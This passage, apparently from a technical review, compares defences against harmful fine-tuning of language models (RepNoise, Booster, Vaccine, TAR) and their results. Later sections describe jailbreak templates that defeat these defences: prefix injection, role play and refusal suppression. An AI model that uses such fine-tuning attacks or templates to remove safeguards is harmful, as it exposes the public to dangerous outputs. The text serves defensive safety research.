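RepNoise kept average harmfulness between 0.08 and 0.13 in all six attacks. Scores from a second judge, a version of GPT-4 that rated answers from 1 to 5, were broadly consistent with this. The original chat model scored 1.23, the undefended model 4.27 after a strong attack, and the RepNoise model 1.81 after the same attack. Vaccine helped only against the weakest attack. RepNoise also worked on a separate task, continuing toxic text. After attacks with 351 examples, toxicity was 0.00 to 0.07 with RepNoise and 0.40 to 0.74 without a defence.

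These are best-case figures, because the defender trained on the very examples the attacker later used. Rosati and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test, in which the defence trained on 5,000 BeaverTails examples and the attack used 5,000 others. Harmfulness still reached only 0.08 to 0.12. They also withheld whole categories of harm from the defence and attacked with 1,000 examples from a withheld category:

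| Withheld category | No defence | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| Privacy | 0.51 to 0.75 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Toxic content | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| Violence | 0.52 to 0.75 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
| Sexually explicit content | 0.53 to 0.81 | 0.00 to 0.01 |

Each range covers the three learning rates. Protection clearly carried over to new subjects. But the withheld questions came from the same dataset as the rest, and one model, Alpaca-7B, wrote BeaverTails' harmful answers. Because RepNoise scrambles the activations on answers, a shared writing style could explain some of the transfer. The defence has also failed against harmful questions from another dataset.

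RepNoise also worked better with more defence data. With only 1,000 pairs, harmfulness after the attacks ranged from 0.28 to 0.73, but with 2,500 pairs, the defence held against all but the strongest attack.

### A fragile recipe

The good results depend on the right settings. Doubling the defence's learning rate raised harmfulness after the strongest attack from 0.12 to 0.74, and making two passes through the data raised it to 0.78. The random seed, which fixes arbitrary choices such as the order of the examples, also made a large difference. Seed 42, used for the main results, gave 0.11 under the strongest attack, while seeds 7 and 17 gave 0.75 and 0.77. Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues say the defence remains effective with seed 17, which conflicts with their table. A developer can test several versions and release the best, but it can test them only against attacks it thinks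 of.

RepNoise also depends on earlier safety training. In the plain Llama2-7B, which has had none, RepNoise lowered harmfulness from 0.58 to 0.08, but fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples at the highest learning rate raised it to 0.73.

The experimenters repeated the main attacks on Llama2-13B-chat and four smaller Qwen models, after searching for new settings for each. Scores after the attacks never exceeded 0.12 and were often zero. Many of the very low scores came from models that could no longer write sensible English. When asked about stealing corn from the roadside, one attacked Qwen model replied that corn "is considered stolen by people who are eating corn". This arguably counts as a success for released weights, because a broken model is useless to an attacker. It would be a problem for a fine-tuning service, because a customer who accidentally uploaded a few bad examples could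 also end up with a broken model.

### What happens to ordinary use

Llama2-7B-chat scored only slightly lower on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning after RepNoise. Its score fell from 0.46 to 0.45 on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and from 0.74 to 0.72 on ARC, a set of science questions. The ARC drop was the largest on any of the seven benchmarks.

The defended model was less likely to fully answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as what a bomb is. Full answers fell from 88% to 71%, mostly because partial refusals rose from 4% to 17%. A user would probably notice the increase in refusals, though Rosati and colleagues call it small.

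The model defended with RepNoise could still learn harmless tasks. The experimenters fine-tuned the defended and undefended models on five tasks that turn text into structured data, such as a restaurant description into a list of its attributes. Both models had the same ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words the output shares with a reference answer, on four of the tasks. The defended model scored 0.01 higher on the fifth.

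They then attacked the fine-tuned models with 1,000 harmful examples at the lowest learning rate. The undefended models reached harmfulness scores of 0.55 to 0.75. The defended models stayed at or below 0.08 after fine-tuning on four of the tasks, but reached 0.27 after fine-tuning on CACAPO, a set of Dutch and English news reports. Ordinary fine-tuning may therefore weaken the defence.

### How deep the removal goes

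Rosati and colleagues attribute RepNoise's success to removing harmful information from every layer, not just the last few. To test this, they froze parts of the 32-layer network during the defence, so that RepNoise could not change them, and then attacked the resulting model.

| Frozen during the defence | 3 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 | 3 × 10⁻⁵, 10,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
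| Output head | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Layers 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Layers 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| (No defence) | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

RepNoise still worked when the last dozen layers were frozen, but not when the first eleven were. This is good evidence that it needs to change the early layers, but weaker evidence about why, because the settings had been tuned for training the whole network and the method breaks easily when anything changes. These problems seem to explain why freezing the last layer alone ruined the defence against one attack, while freezing a block of layers that appears to include it did not.

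The second test applied the output head to each layer's activations and measured the probability of harmful and harmless answers. Training with only the stability and ascent terms made harmful answers less probable mainly towards the last layers, while RepNoise made them less probable throughout the network. But RepNoise's training directly raises the harmful loss at every layer using the same output head, so this result mostly confirms that the training achieved its objective.

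The third test used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a layer's activations whether a text is harmful. If RepNoise removes information about harm, the probes should be less accurate. Rosati and colleagues trained them on activations from 15,000 BeaverTails examples. Attacking the undefended model did not make the probes more accurate, which fits the premise that an attack uses information already in the model. Probes were significantly less accurate on a RepNoise model than on the original, and they present this as evidence that RepNoise removed information about harm.

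However, that RepNoise model was an earlier version with β = 4 instead of 0.001. Although β = 4 removed more of the information, it failed against the strongest attack in the settings search, with a harmfulness of 0.65. When the experimenters repeated the probe test on the version that does resist attacks, average accuracy was only 0.003 below the original model's, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). That version therefore kept nearly all of the information, at least in a form a linear probe can read. RepNoise may still have removed something these probes cannot detect, because recognising a harmful answer is a different skill from writing one.

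## How does Booster slow the learning of harmful answers?

Booster simulates an attack during safety training. At each step, it works out how much the model would learn from one step of harmful fine-tuning, then adjusts the weights to reduce that amount. The aim is to make harmful answers slow to learn, whereas Vaccine tries to make refusals withstand a disturbance and RepNoise tries to remove what an attacker could use.

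### Harmful perturbation

Huang and colleagues use the term "harmful perturbation" for a single ordinary gradient step on harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

The Booster paper's evidence comes from fine-tuning two copies of the same model. In the copy trained on purely harmful data, harmful loss fell, even on unseen examples, and the harmful score climbed steeply. In the copy trained only on film reviews, harmful loss rose slightly and the harmful score barely moved.

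Huang and colleagues conclude that harmful perturbation is the root cause of broken refusals. This nearly restates how training works, because gradient descent on any data lowers the loss on that data. The results for unseen examples are more useful to a defender. If learning some harmful answers also teaches the model others, a developer can simulate the attack with its own harmful examples, without seeing the attacker's. This relies on the two sets being similar, and in these experiments both came from BeaverTails.

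### The objective and one training step

Booster adds a penalty to plain safety training:

min_w f(w) + λ [ h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖) ]

Here f is the alignment loss and h is the harmful loss on the developer's own harmful examples. The gradient ∇h(w) points in the direction that raises the harmful loss fastest, so subtracting it simulates an attacker's step, which lowers that loss. Dividing the gradient by its length makes the step α long, however steep the loss is. The term in square brackets is how much one such step would reduce the harmful loss. The weight λ sets how much this reduction matters relative to learning the refusals. By default, α is 0.1 and λ is 5.

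To minimise the penalty, the program needs its gradient, and part of that is expensive. When the weights change, the direction of the simulated step changes too, and tracking this requires second derivatives of the loss. Booster leaves them out by treating the direction as fixed. Huang and colleagues borrowed this shortcut from meta-learning, which usually trains a model so that it will learn new tasks quickly. The update becomes

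w_{t+1} = w_t − η [ ∇f(w_t) + λ ( ∇h(w_t) − ∇h(w_t − α ∇h(w_t)/‖∇h(w_t)‖) ) ]

Each update takes three passes through the model. Booster runs a batch of refusals to get ∇f, then a batch of harmful answers to get ∇h. Next, it takes the simulated step and runs the same harmful answers again to get the gradient at the new position. Finally, it combines the three gradients and applies the result to the original weights, discarding the simulated step.

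### Flatness and height

The penalty is smaller where the harmful loss is flatter, as a model with a single weight w shows. Let the harmful loss be h(w) = w²/2, so that its gradient is w. At w = 2, the gradient is 2, and a simulated step of length 0.1 moves the weight to 1.9. The harmful loss falls from 2 to 1.805, so the penalty is 0.195. At w = 1, the gradient is only 1, and a step of the same length lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.405, for a penalty of 0.095.

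The update follows this slope. The gradient is 2 before the simulated step and 1.9 after it, a difference of 0.1. With λ = 5 and a learning rate of 0.1, and leaving the refusals aside, the weight moves from 2 to 2 − 0.1 × 5 × 0.1 = 1.95. Further updates carry it towards the flat bottom of the curve at w = 0. (With only one weight, the shortcut loses nothing, because the direction of the step stays the same until w reaches zero.)

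But the bottom of this curve is also where the harmful loss is lowest and the model is best at producing harmful answers. Because the penalty rewards flatness rather than a high harmful loss, on its own it can make a model more harmful. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule for this kind of penalty. For a small step, the harmful loss falls by approximately α‖∇h(w)‖, the step size times the steepness. The formula does not include the height of the loss. In the example, it gives 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, close to the exact 0.195.

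The harmful loss can be flat where it is high as well as where it is low, and a defender wants the model to end where it is both flat and high. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) argues that the alignment loss ensures this height, because a model that learns to refuse must keep its harmful loss high. It also shows that Booster's update is a special case of the paper's method, which varies the weight of the penalty from step to step.

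Measurements from the Booster experiments only partly support that account:

| | Before safety training | After plain safety training | After Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment loss | 1.284 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| Harmful loss | 1.582 | 3.920 | 1.736 |

Both methods taught the refusals almost perfectly, but only plain safety training raised the harmful loss much. If these losses are the usual averages per token (a word or part of a word), the Booster model gave each successive token of a compliant answer a typical probability of about 18%, compared with 2% after plain safety training. A model can refuse and still predict compliant answers this well, perhaps because the first few words determine whether it refuses, so it can make a compliant opening unlikely and remain good at predicting the rest. Huang and colleagues call the low harmful loss "a strange phenomenon" and conjecture that the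 penalty changes how much the harmful loss rises as the model learns to refuse.

The difference appears during later fine-tuning on data with a poison ratio of 0.1. After plain safety training, the harmful loss starts high and falls quickly. After Booster, it starts lower but falls slowly, and after 2,000 steps it is well above that of the plainly trained model. Booster therefore protects the model by slowing harmful learning, even though the model starts closer to the attacker's goal.

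A defender could instead aim for a high harmful loss after the simulated attack. Huang and colleagues tried a version of this, but the harmful loss exploded and the model repeated a single word whatever the prompt. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) takes this route with a different loss. Its method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), was developed at about the same time as Booster, for models with released weights. TAR starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and repeatedly simulates attacks of up to 64 training steps, where Booster simulates one. It then changes the original weights so that the attacked model would do badly, while a further loss preserves performance on ordinary text. The training ran on eight 80-gigabyte graphics processors. To restrict knowledge useful for weapons, TAR makes the attacked model's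 predictions as uncertain as possible, because raising the attacker's loss had worked only for the first few steps of each simulated attack before the loss fell again. To protect refusals, it trains the attacked model to prefer a refusal to a compliant answer. On biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25%, accuracy averaged over 26 kinds of attack was 35.2% with TAR and 70.5% without a defence, but TAR also cut the model's score on unrelated exam questions from 67.3 to 54.7. TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. Averaged over five attacks, the model still complied with 63.9% of adversarial requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model.

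### Results on direct requests

Huang and colleagues compared the three alignment-stage defences on Llama2-7B with the film-review recipe. All the harmful requests were direct. The table gives harmful scores as percentages.

| Poison ratio p | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 61.7 |
| RepNoise | 1.2 | 20.7 | 32.1 | 45.6 | 55.5 |
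| Vaccine | 1.3 | 12.1 | 28.3 | 44.1 | 55.2 |
| Booster | 1.9 | 4.8 | 8.3 | 14.2 | 25.5 |

The four models score almost the same with clean data, so the gaps in the other columns reflect differences in resistance to harmful examples. At the default ratio of 0.1, Booster's score is about a quarter of that for plain safety training. Its accuracy on the customer's task stays at 92 to 93% throughout. Even with clean data, Booster avoids the loss of accuracy that follows plain safety training. The authors suggest this may be because the penalty keeps the model from concentrating on refusals alone.

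Booster delays the damage but does not stop it. Huang and colleagues also held p at 0.1 and varied the size of the fine-tuning set. They always made 20 passes through the set, so a larger one meant more training steps.

| Fine-tuning examples | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 13.6 | 33.7 | 63.9 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| RepNoise | 13.3 | 32.1 | 58.2 | 68.6 | 73.1 |
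| Vaccine | 4.5 | 28.3 | 53.6 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| Booster | 3.8 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 33.6 | 50.9 |

Booster scores almost exactly the same with 2,000 examples as plain safety training does with 1,000. By that measure, it roughly doubles the data and training steps an attacker needs. That might be enough to protect a fine-tuning service that limits the size of each job, but it would hardly hinder someone who has downloaded the weights.

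Booster's protection may wear off partly because it simulates only a single short step of an attack. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* proves, for a simplified, bowl-shaped loss, that the limit on an attacker's progress depends on the gradients at every step of the attack. Booster flattens the harmful loss around the released weights, and an attacker who trains for long enough may move beyond the flat region.

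Results on other customer tasks were mixed. On AGNEWS, which involves sorting news items by topic, Booster scored 7.1 and plain safety training 30.7. Booster barely helped on AlpacaEval, where the model learns to follow general instructions (36.7 against 40.7). That run used only 700 examples but went through them 100 times, taking 7,000 steps instead of 2,000. The longer training may explain the weak result, or open-ended instructions may be harder to defend against than one-word labels. For the maths problems in GSM8K, the paper gives two sets of scores for what should be the same setting. Booster trails Vaccine in one (6.4 against 3.7) and is slightly ahead in the other (9.5 against 10.5).

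Booster did well on newer models. With film reviews at p = 0.1, the harmful scores were:

| | Llama2-7B | Gemma2-9B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 33.7 | 64.3 | 25.5 |
| RepNoise | 32.1 | 63.6 | 33.9 |
| Vaccine | 28.3 | 45.0 | 16.8 |
| Booster | 8.3 | 11.2 | 1.6 |

The paper reports no error bars, but three of its runs are effectively repeats. Setting λ or α to zero removes the penalty and turns Booster into plain safety training, so those two runs should match the baseline. The three scores were 27.0, 31.8 and 33.7. Testing on 1,000 requests gives each score a standard error of only about 1.5 points, so training itself probably varies from run to run. This variation is far too small to explain Booster's lead of 25 points at p = 0.1, but it could explain Vaccine's lead of 5.4 points and RepNoise's of 1.6.

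Tests by other teams show a smaller gap between Booster and Vaccine. In a small experiment by Akram and colleagues, every model refused all the harmful prompts before the attack. Afterwards, the Booster model still refused 50% and the Vaccine model 30%, but a moderation system rated their answers almost equally harmful, at 0.401 and 0.411. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) reports average harmful scores over three random seeds of 0.674 for Booster and 0.680 for Vaccine, on a scale from 0 to 1. This result suggests that Booster's large lead in the original comparison depends on the test conditions. It does not refute that comparison, because an attack strong enough to overwhelm both defences would also produce nearly equal scores.

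### How narrow the good settings are

Booster needs few harmful examples, but its settings must be chosen carefully. With 50 harmful examples in the safety training, the model's harmful score after the attack was 5.1, about as good as with 5,000. With 20 it was 54.0, and with 5 it was 65.9, roughly double the score for plain safety training, which uses no harmful examples.

The penalty weight λ has a similar cliff:

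| Penalty weight λ | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score (%) | 27.0 | 25.6 | 26.0 | 8.3 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 23.4 | 77.2 |

So does the size of the simulated step:

| Step size α | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score (%) | 31.8 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 72.4 | 78.0 | 75.3 |

Penalty weights (λ) from 5 to 20 work well, but a weight of 1 does almost nothing and a weight of 100 leaves the model far worse off than plain safety training. Increasing the step size from 0.1 to 0.5 is just as damaging. Huang and colleagues suggest that a penalty that is too heavy stops the model from learning its refusals properly, and that a step that is too long no longer resembles real fine-tuning and can make training unstable. Another possible reason for the failure at λ = 100, based on the one-weight example, is that when the penalty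 outweighs the alignment loss, the easiest flat region to reach may be the one where harmful answers are likely. The paper does not test any of these explanations.

Accuracy on film reviews was 93.6% at λ = 100 and 92.7% at α = 0.5, about the same as with good settings. A developer would therefore have to attack its own model to find out that the defence had failed.

The best settings also differ between customer tasks, which Huang and colleagues list as a limitation. A provider has to choose the settings before it knows what its customers will train on. Huang and colleagues kept to this constraint by using the same settings for all four tasks in their comparison.

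Booster makes three passes per update, so its safety training takes about three times as long as plain safety training. It also needs 57.9 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 49.3 for plain safety training and 72.5 for RepNoise. Booster seems to reduce general ability only slightly. Before any customer fine-tuning, a Gemma2-9B model trained with Booster solved 13.4% of GSM8K problems, compared with 13.8% for plain safety training, 12.8% for RepNoise and 9.5% for Vaccine.

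### Why RepNoise looks so much weaker here

RepNoise withstood all six main attacks in its own paper but did hardly better than plain safety training in the Booster experiments. The two teams tested it under very different conditions, and several of the differences could explain the gap. These explanations are untested, apart from some evidence on the starting model.

Rosati and colleagues defended a chat model that already refused harmful requests, whereas Huang and colleagues started from plain Llama2-7B and had to teach it to refuse while adding the defence. RepNoise also largely failed on plain Llama2-7B in Rosati and colleagues' paper, so the starting model probably explains part of the difference.

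The training recipe may matter as much. In the RepNoise paper, a second pass through the data was enough to ruin the defence, while the standard recipe in the Booster experiments makes 20 passes at a learning rate 25 times higher. The rates are not directly comparable, because Huang and colleagues trained with LoRA, which usually calls for higher ones. LoRA might also weaken RepNoise, which depends on changing the model's early layers, because it restricts how the weights can change. Huang and colleagues also used the values of α and β from the RepNoise paper, but tried five perturbation budgets for Vaccine to find the best. Because RepNoise is so sensitive, the comparison may have been unfair to it.

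The attacks also differed. Rosati and colleagues used only harmful data, while 90% of the data in the Booster experiments was harmless. The defended model was less resistant after fine-tuning on CACAPO, which hints that training on harmless text might undo some of the scrambling that RepNoise relies on.

The choice between averaging ratings and counting flagged answers can explain little, because counting flagged answers would still have shown a clear benefit from RepNoise in its own experiments. Suppose the classifier in those experiments flags every answer it rates at 0.5 or above. After the strongest attack, the average rating was 0.12 with RepNoise and 0.73 for the undefended model, so the classifier would flag at most 24% of answers with RepNoise and at least 46% without it.

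RepNoise also did poorly in the tests by Tamirisa and colleagues. After their five attacks, a Llama-2-7B model with RepNoise complied with 74.5% of adversarial requests on average, slightly more than the 72.5% for an ordinary Llama-3-8B chat model. RepNoise's weak results are therefore not confined to one laboratory's set-up, although this comparison does not isolate the effect of RepNoise because the underlying models differ.

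## What happens when harmful requests arrive in a template the defence never saw?

Most of the protection disappears. After a harmful fine-tuning attack that used direct requests, a Llama2-7B model defended with Booster had a harmful score of 3.5. Jiang and Pan found in *MetaDefense* (2025) that the score rose to between 50 and 64 when the attacker put the requests in an unseen template. Vaccine and RepNoise protected the model less against direct requests, and the scores with these defences rose too. It is less clear how much of this damage comes from the fine-tuning, because one of the templates gets past the model's refusals even when the fine-tuning data contain nothing harmful.

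### The experiment

Jiang and Pan closely followed the setup of the Booster experiments but changed the form of the attacker's requests. Their safety training data consisted of 2,500 harmful requests with refusals, 2,500 with compliant answers, and 5,000 harmless requests with ordinary answers. All the harmful requests in this data were in direct form.

They then fine-tuned each model on the usual mix of 900 ordinary examples (film reviews, news topics or maths problems) and 100 harmful ones, but wrapped all the harmful requests in the same template. They wrapped new harmful requests in the same template, gave them to the fine-tuned model, and counted the harmful answers with the BeaverTails moderation model. For comparison, they ran the same attack with direct requests throughout. The attacker's requests never overlapped with the defender's.

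Jiang and Pan did this with three models. Llama2-7B had no prior safety training, but Alibaba had already trained its chat model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests, and Meta had done the same with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For these two chat models, "unseen" therefore means only that the template was absent from the training Jiang and Pan added. Alibaba and Meta may well have already trained them against similar templates.

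The paper mainly introduces a new defence, which checks requests and partly written answers for harm, so its authors had an incentive to find weaknesses in the older ones. But the results for direct requests suggest that they tested Booster fairly, at least on this model. With film reviews, plain safety training scored 43.5, RepNoise 39.9, Vaccine 37.5 and Booster 3.3. The order is the same as in the Booster paper, where Booster did worse, scoring 8.3.

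### The three templates

- Prefix injection dictates an eager opening for the answer.
- Role play asks the model to answer as an invented character who has no restrictions.
- Refusal suppression sets rules that forbid apologies, disclaimers and words that often appear in refusals.

All three templates are familiar jailbreaks. They keep the harmful question in the text word for word, rather than putting it into code or another language. A separate classifier that Jiang and Pan trained on direct requests still recognised nearly all of those wrapped in the templates.

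Prefix injection works differently on different models. With the chat models, the user's message asks the model to begin its answer with a given opening. With Llama2-7B, the opening seems to be already in place at the start of the answer, so the model only has to continue from there. This is a stronger attack because it skips the first few words, where a refusal would normally begin. Anyone who holds the weights can write the start of the model's answer, but a customer of a hosted service may not be able to.

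### Results on Llama2-7B

The table gives harmful scores averaged over the three tasks. The figures in brackets show how much each defence reduced the score relative to plain safety training.

| | Direct | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 78.8 | 82.0 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| Plain safety training | 38.8 | 78.2 | 58.9 | 60.2 |
| RepNoise | 36.3 (6%) | 75.2 (4%) | 44.8 (24%) | 58.7 (2%) |
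| Vaccine | 25.7 (34%) | 71.0 (9%) | 32.2 (45%) | 53.7 (11%) |
| Booster | 3.5 (91%) | 63.6 (19%) | 50.1 (15%) | 54.5 (9%) |

Booster removes 91% of the harmful answers when the requests are direct, but only 9% to 19% when they come in a template. With any of the three templates, a Booster model gives more harmful answers than a plainly trained model gives to direct requests (38.8). Adding a template therefore increases harmful answers by more than Booster reduces them on direct requests.

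Plain safety training also transfers poorly to unseen templates. Compared with no safety training, it cuts the harmful score by about half for direct requests, about a quarter for role play and refusal suppression, and only 5% for prefix injection. Part of the weakness is therefore in the refusals the defences are trying to preserve.

RepNoise removed only 6% of harmful answers to direct requests, so we can learn almost nothing from its poor results with templates about whether its protection carries over to them.

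Vaccine is an exception to the general pattern. Compared with plain safety training, it cuts the harmful score by a larger percentage with role play (45%) than with direct requests (34%). Role play raises the Vaccine model's score by 6.5 points, but it raises the plainly trained model's score by 20.1. The results for each task show where this difference comes from. Each cell gives the harmful scores for plain safety training, Vaccine and Booster, in that order.

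| | Film reviews | News topics | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 43.5 / 37.5 / 3.3 | 40.7 / 27.1 / 3.0 | 32.3 / 12.4 / 4.3 |
| Prefix injection | 80.3 / 75.4 / 62.2 | 79.7 / 75.4 / 66.2 | 74.6 / 62.3 / 62.5 |
| Role play | 70.4 / 43.3 / 56.5 | 67.4 / 35.8 / 54.5 | 39.0 / 17.6 / 39.2 |
| Refusal suppression | 72.8 / 67.2 / 65.0 | 72.3 / 62.7 / 63.4 | 35.4 / 31.2 / 35.0 |

Vaccine's advantage on role play comes from film reviews and news topics. On maths problems, its score is 62% lower than plain training's for direct requests and 55% lower for role play, so its protection weakens slightly, as expected. Booster does no better than plain training on maths problems against role play or refusal suppression.

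As in the Booster experiments, accuracy on the customer's task did not reveal the attack. The Booster model's average accuracy over the three tasks was between 64.7% and 65.5%, whichever form the harmful requests took.

Defences that act after the alignment stage also did poorly on unseen templates. BackdoorAlign mixes safety examples marked with a secret prompt into the customer's data. PTST uses one system prompt (standing instructions to the model) during fine-tuning and another when the model is in use. With prefix injection, BackdoorAlign scored 79.0 and PTST scored 78.4, no better than plain safety training.

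In the Booster paper, Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which RepNoise and TAR fail in what they call "some corner attack cases". Failures on three well-known jailbreak templates are harder to dismiss as corner cases.

### How far to trust single runs

Jiang and Pan ran each experiment in *MetaDefense* once. In the methods checklist for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference where they presented the paper, they explain that repeats would be expensive and that their improvements are large. That is a reasonable argument for trusting their own method's lead, but it doesn't apply to the smaller differences between the older defences.

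The main result, a rise of 47 to 60 points in Booster's average score when the attacker uses a template, is far too large to be noise. The smallest rise for any single task is 30.7 points, for refusal suppression with maths problems, whereas three runs in the Booster paper that should have matched differed by at most 6.7 points. A gap as small as the one between Vaccine and Booster on refusal suppression (53.7 against 54.5) is not significant. Single runs are least reliable for RepNoise, since in its own paper a change of random seed could turn a successful defence into a failed one.

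On role play, Vaccine beats plain training by 21 to 32 points on each of the three tasks, so the benefit is probably real. The claim that Vaccine works better on role play than on direct requests is less certain, because it depends on comparing two percentages, each with its own error.

### Results on the chat models

The chat models give a more confusing picture. These are again averages over the three tasks.

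| | Direct | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen-2.5-3B** | | | | |
| No added safety training | 52.0 | 69.4 | 66.0 | 65.3 |
| Plain safety training | 19.5 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 55.5 |
| RepNoise | 21.6 | 67.0 | 39.5 | 58.6 |
| Vaccine | 14.1 | 55.8 | 21.4 | 40.3 |
| Booster | 42.2 | 60.2 | 55.6 | 68.9 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | | | | |
| No added safety training | 71.4 | 75.9 | 73.7 | 69.3 |
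| Plain safety training | 33.7 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 62.1 |
| RepNoise | 38.8 | 60.8 | 47.9 | 66.6 |
| Vaccine | 20.8 | 53.8 | 38.6 | 47.7 |
| Booster | 31.3 | 56.5 | 49.2 | 51.8 |

(For RepNoise on Qwen with prefix injection, the paper's summary table has 64.6, which is the score for news topics alone. The average of the three tasks in the full table is 67.0.)

With prefix injection, all three defences did worse than plain safety training on both chat models. This was true for every task, which makes 18 comparisons in the same direction. A developer who expected this attack would have done better with no special defence, at least against a short attack. When Jiang and Pan fine-tuned the Qwen models for longer on news topics with prefix injection, the advantage disappeared:

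| Passes through the fine-tuning data | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 41.4 | 66.6 | 74.3 |
| RepNoise | 64.6 | 67.6 | 69.7 |
| Vaccine | 53.7 | 60.9 | 69.2 |
| Booster | 59.4 | 67.6 | 71.2 |

Vaccine held up best against the other two templates. On Qwen, its score was 28% lower than plain training's with direct requests, 24% lower with role play and 27% lower with refusal suppression. On Llama-3.2, the reductions were 38%, 27% and 23%. This protection is modest, but much of it carries over to the other two templates.

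Some of Vaccine's benefit may come from the model learning less of everything. In the runs with direct requests, Vaccine's average accuracy on the customer's tasks was 70.4% on Qwen (73.6% for plain training) and 73.9% on Llama-3.2 (78.6% for plain training). But on Llama2-7B, Vaccine matched plain training's average accuracy and still lowered the harmful score, so learning less can't be the whole explanation.

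### Did Booster fail on Qwen because of its settings?

Oddly, Booster's harmful score on Qwen was 42.2 even with direct requests, more than twice the 19.5 for plain safety training. Jiang and Pan found the same thing when they used high-school chemistry questions as the customer's task. In that test, Booster scored 53.2 with direct requests, against 24.0 for plain training and 42.1 for the chat model with no added safety training.

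Poorly chosen settings are the most likely explanation. In its own paper, Booster worked well on Qwen2-7B, a larger model from the previous generation of the same family. But it needs a well-chosen penalty weight and step size. Jiang and Pan report learning rates and numbers of passes, but they don't give Booster's penalty weight or step size, or describe any search for good values.

The safety training was also much shorter on the chat models. Jiang and Pan made 20 passes through the safety data with Llama2-7B, but only five with Qwen and three with Llama-3.2. If one pass covers the 2,500 refusals in batches of ten, Qwen received 1,250 updates and Llama2-7B received 5,000. Booster has to teach refusals and flatten the harmful loss, and 1,250 updates may not be enough for both. The same number of passes was enough for plain training, which only has to teach refusals.

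The accuracy figures fit this explanation. Qwen averaged 79.5% accuracy on the customer's tasks with no added safety training, 73.6% after plain safety training, and 79.7% after Booster. The Booster model's harmful scores were also closer to those of the model with no added safety training than to those of the plainly trained model. Booster may simply have failed to teach Qwen many new refusals. A harmful score measured just before the attack would settle this, but the paper reports scores for these models only after fine-tuning.

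If the settings were wrong, the Qwen results are poor evidence about templates, because a defence that fails on direct requests has no protection to carry over. Llama-3.2 has nearly the same problem, since Booster's score on direct requests was only 7% lower than plain training's. The case against Booster therefore depends mostly on Llama2-7B, where it clearly worked against direct requests but failed against all three templates. Bad settings can't easily explain both results.

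### RepNoise on a model that suits it

RepNoise was designed for models that already refuse harmful requests, so Llama2-7B was a poor model to test it on. Jiang and Pan also ran a smaller experiment on Llama2-7B-chat, the model that Rosati and colleagues defended in the RepNoise paper. This experiment covers only one customer task, news topics.

| | Direct | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
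|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 67.0 | 73.0 | 72.9 | 66.9 |
| Plain safety training | 11.1 | 56.8 | 55.2 | 66.6 |
| RepNoise | 3.4 | 58.7 | 25.7 | 67.6 |
| Vaccine | 13.9 | 61.8 | 39.9 | 60.1 |
| Booster | 14.3 | 48.7 | 23.3 | 58.4 |

With direct requests, RepNoise had the lowest score of the four trained models, 69% below plain training. It lost all of this protection with prefix injection and refusal suppression, scoring slightly higher than plain training on both. With role play it kept most of the protection, scoring 53% below plain training. These are single runs on a single task, but because RepNoise reduced the score for direct requests here, they are the best available test of whether its protection carries over to templates.

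Booster did slightly worse than plain training on direct requests, but with role play its score was 58% lower than plain training's. Across the four models, the defences most often keep some effect against role play, and most often do nothing or make matters worse against prefix injection.

### Is it the fine-tuning or the template that does the damage?

A template can also work as an ordinary jailbreak, so a high harmfulness score after fine-tuning could mean that the defence failed to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, or only that the template got past refusals that fine-tuning had left intact. Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster were designed to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, not to stop jailbreaks.

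Jiang and Pan ran one directly relevant experiment. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on news topics with different shares of harmful examples, always using the prefix injection template, and then tested it with the same template. When the poison ratio is zero, the fine-tuning data contain no harmful examples and no template.

| Poison ratio p | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 66.1 | 85.7 | 84.0 | 81.4 | 79.4 |
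| Plain safety training | 70.3 | 76.2 | 79.7 | 77.8 | 77.3 |
| RepNoise | 77.9 | 73.7 | 74.4 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Vaccine | 70.8 | 74.1 | 75.4 | 74.3 | 74.0 |
| Booster | 76.4 | 77.4 | 66.2 | 61.3 | 65.2 |

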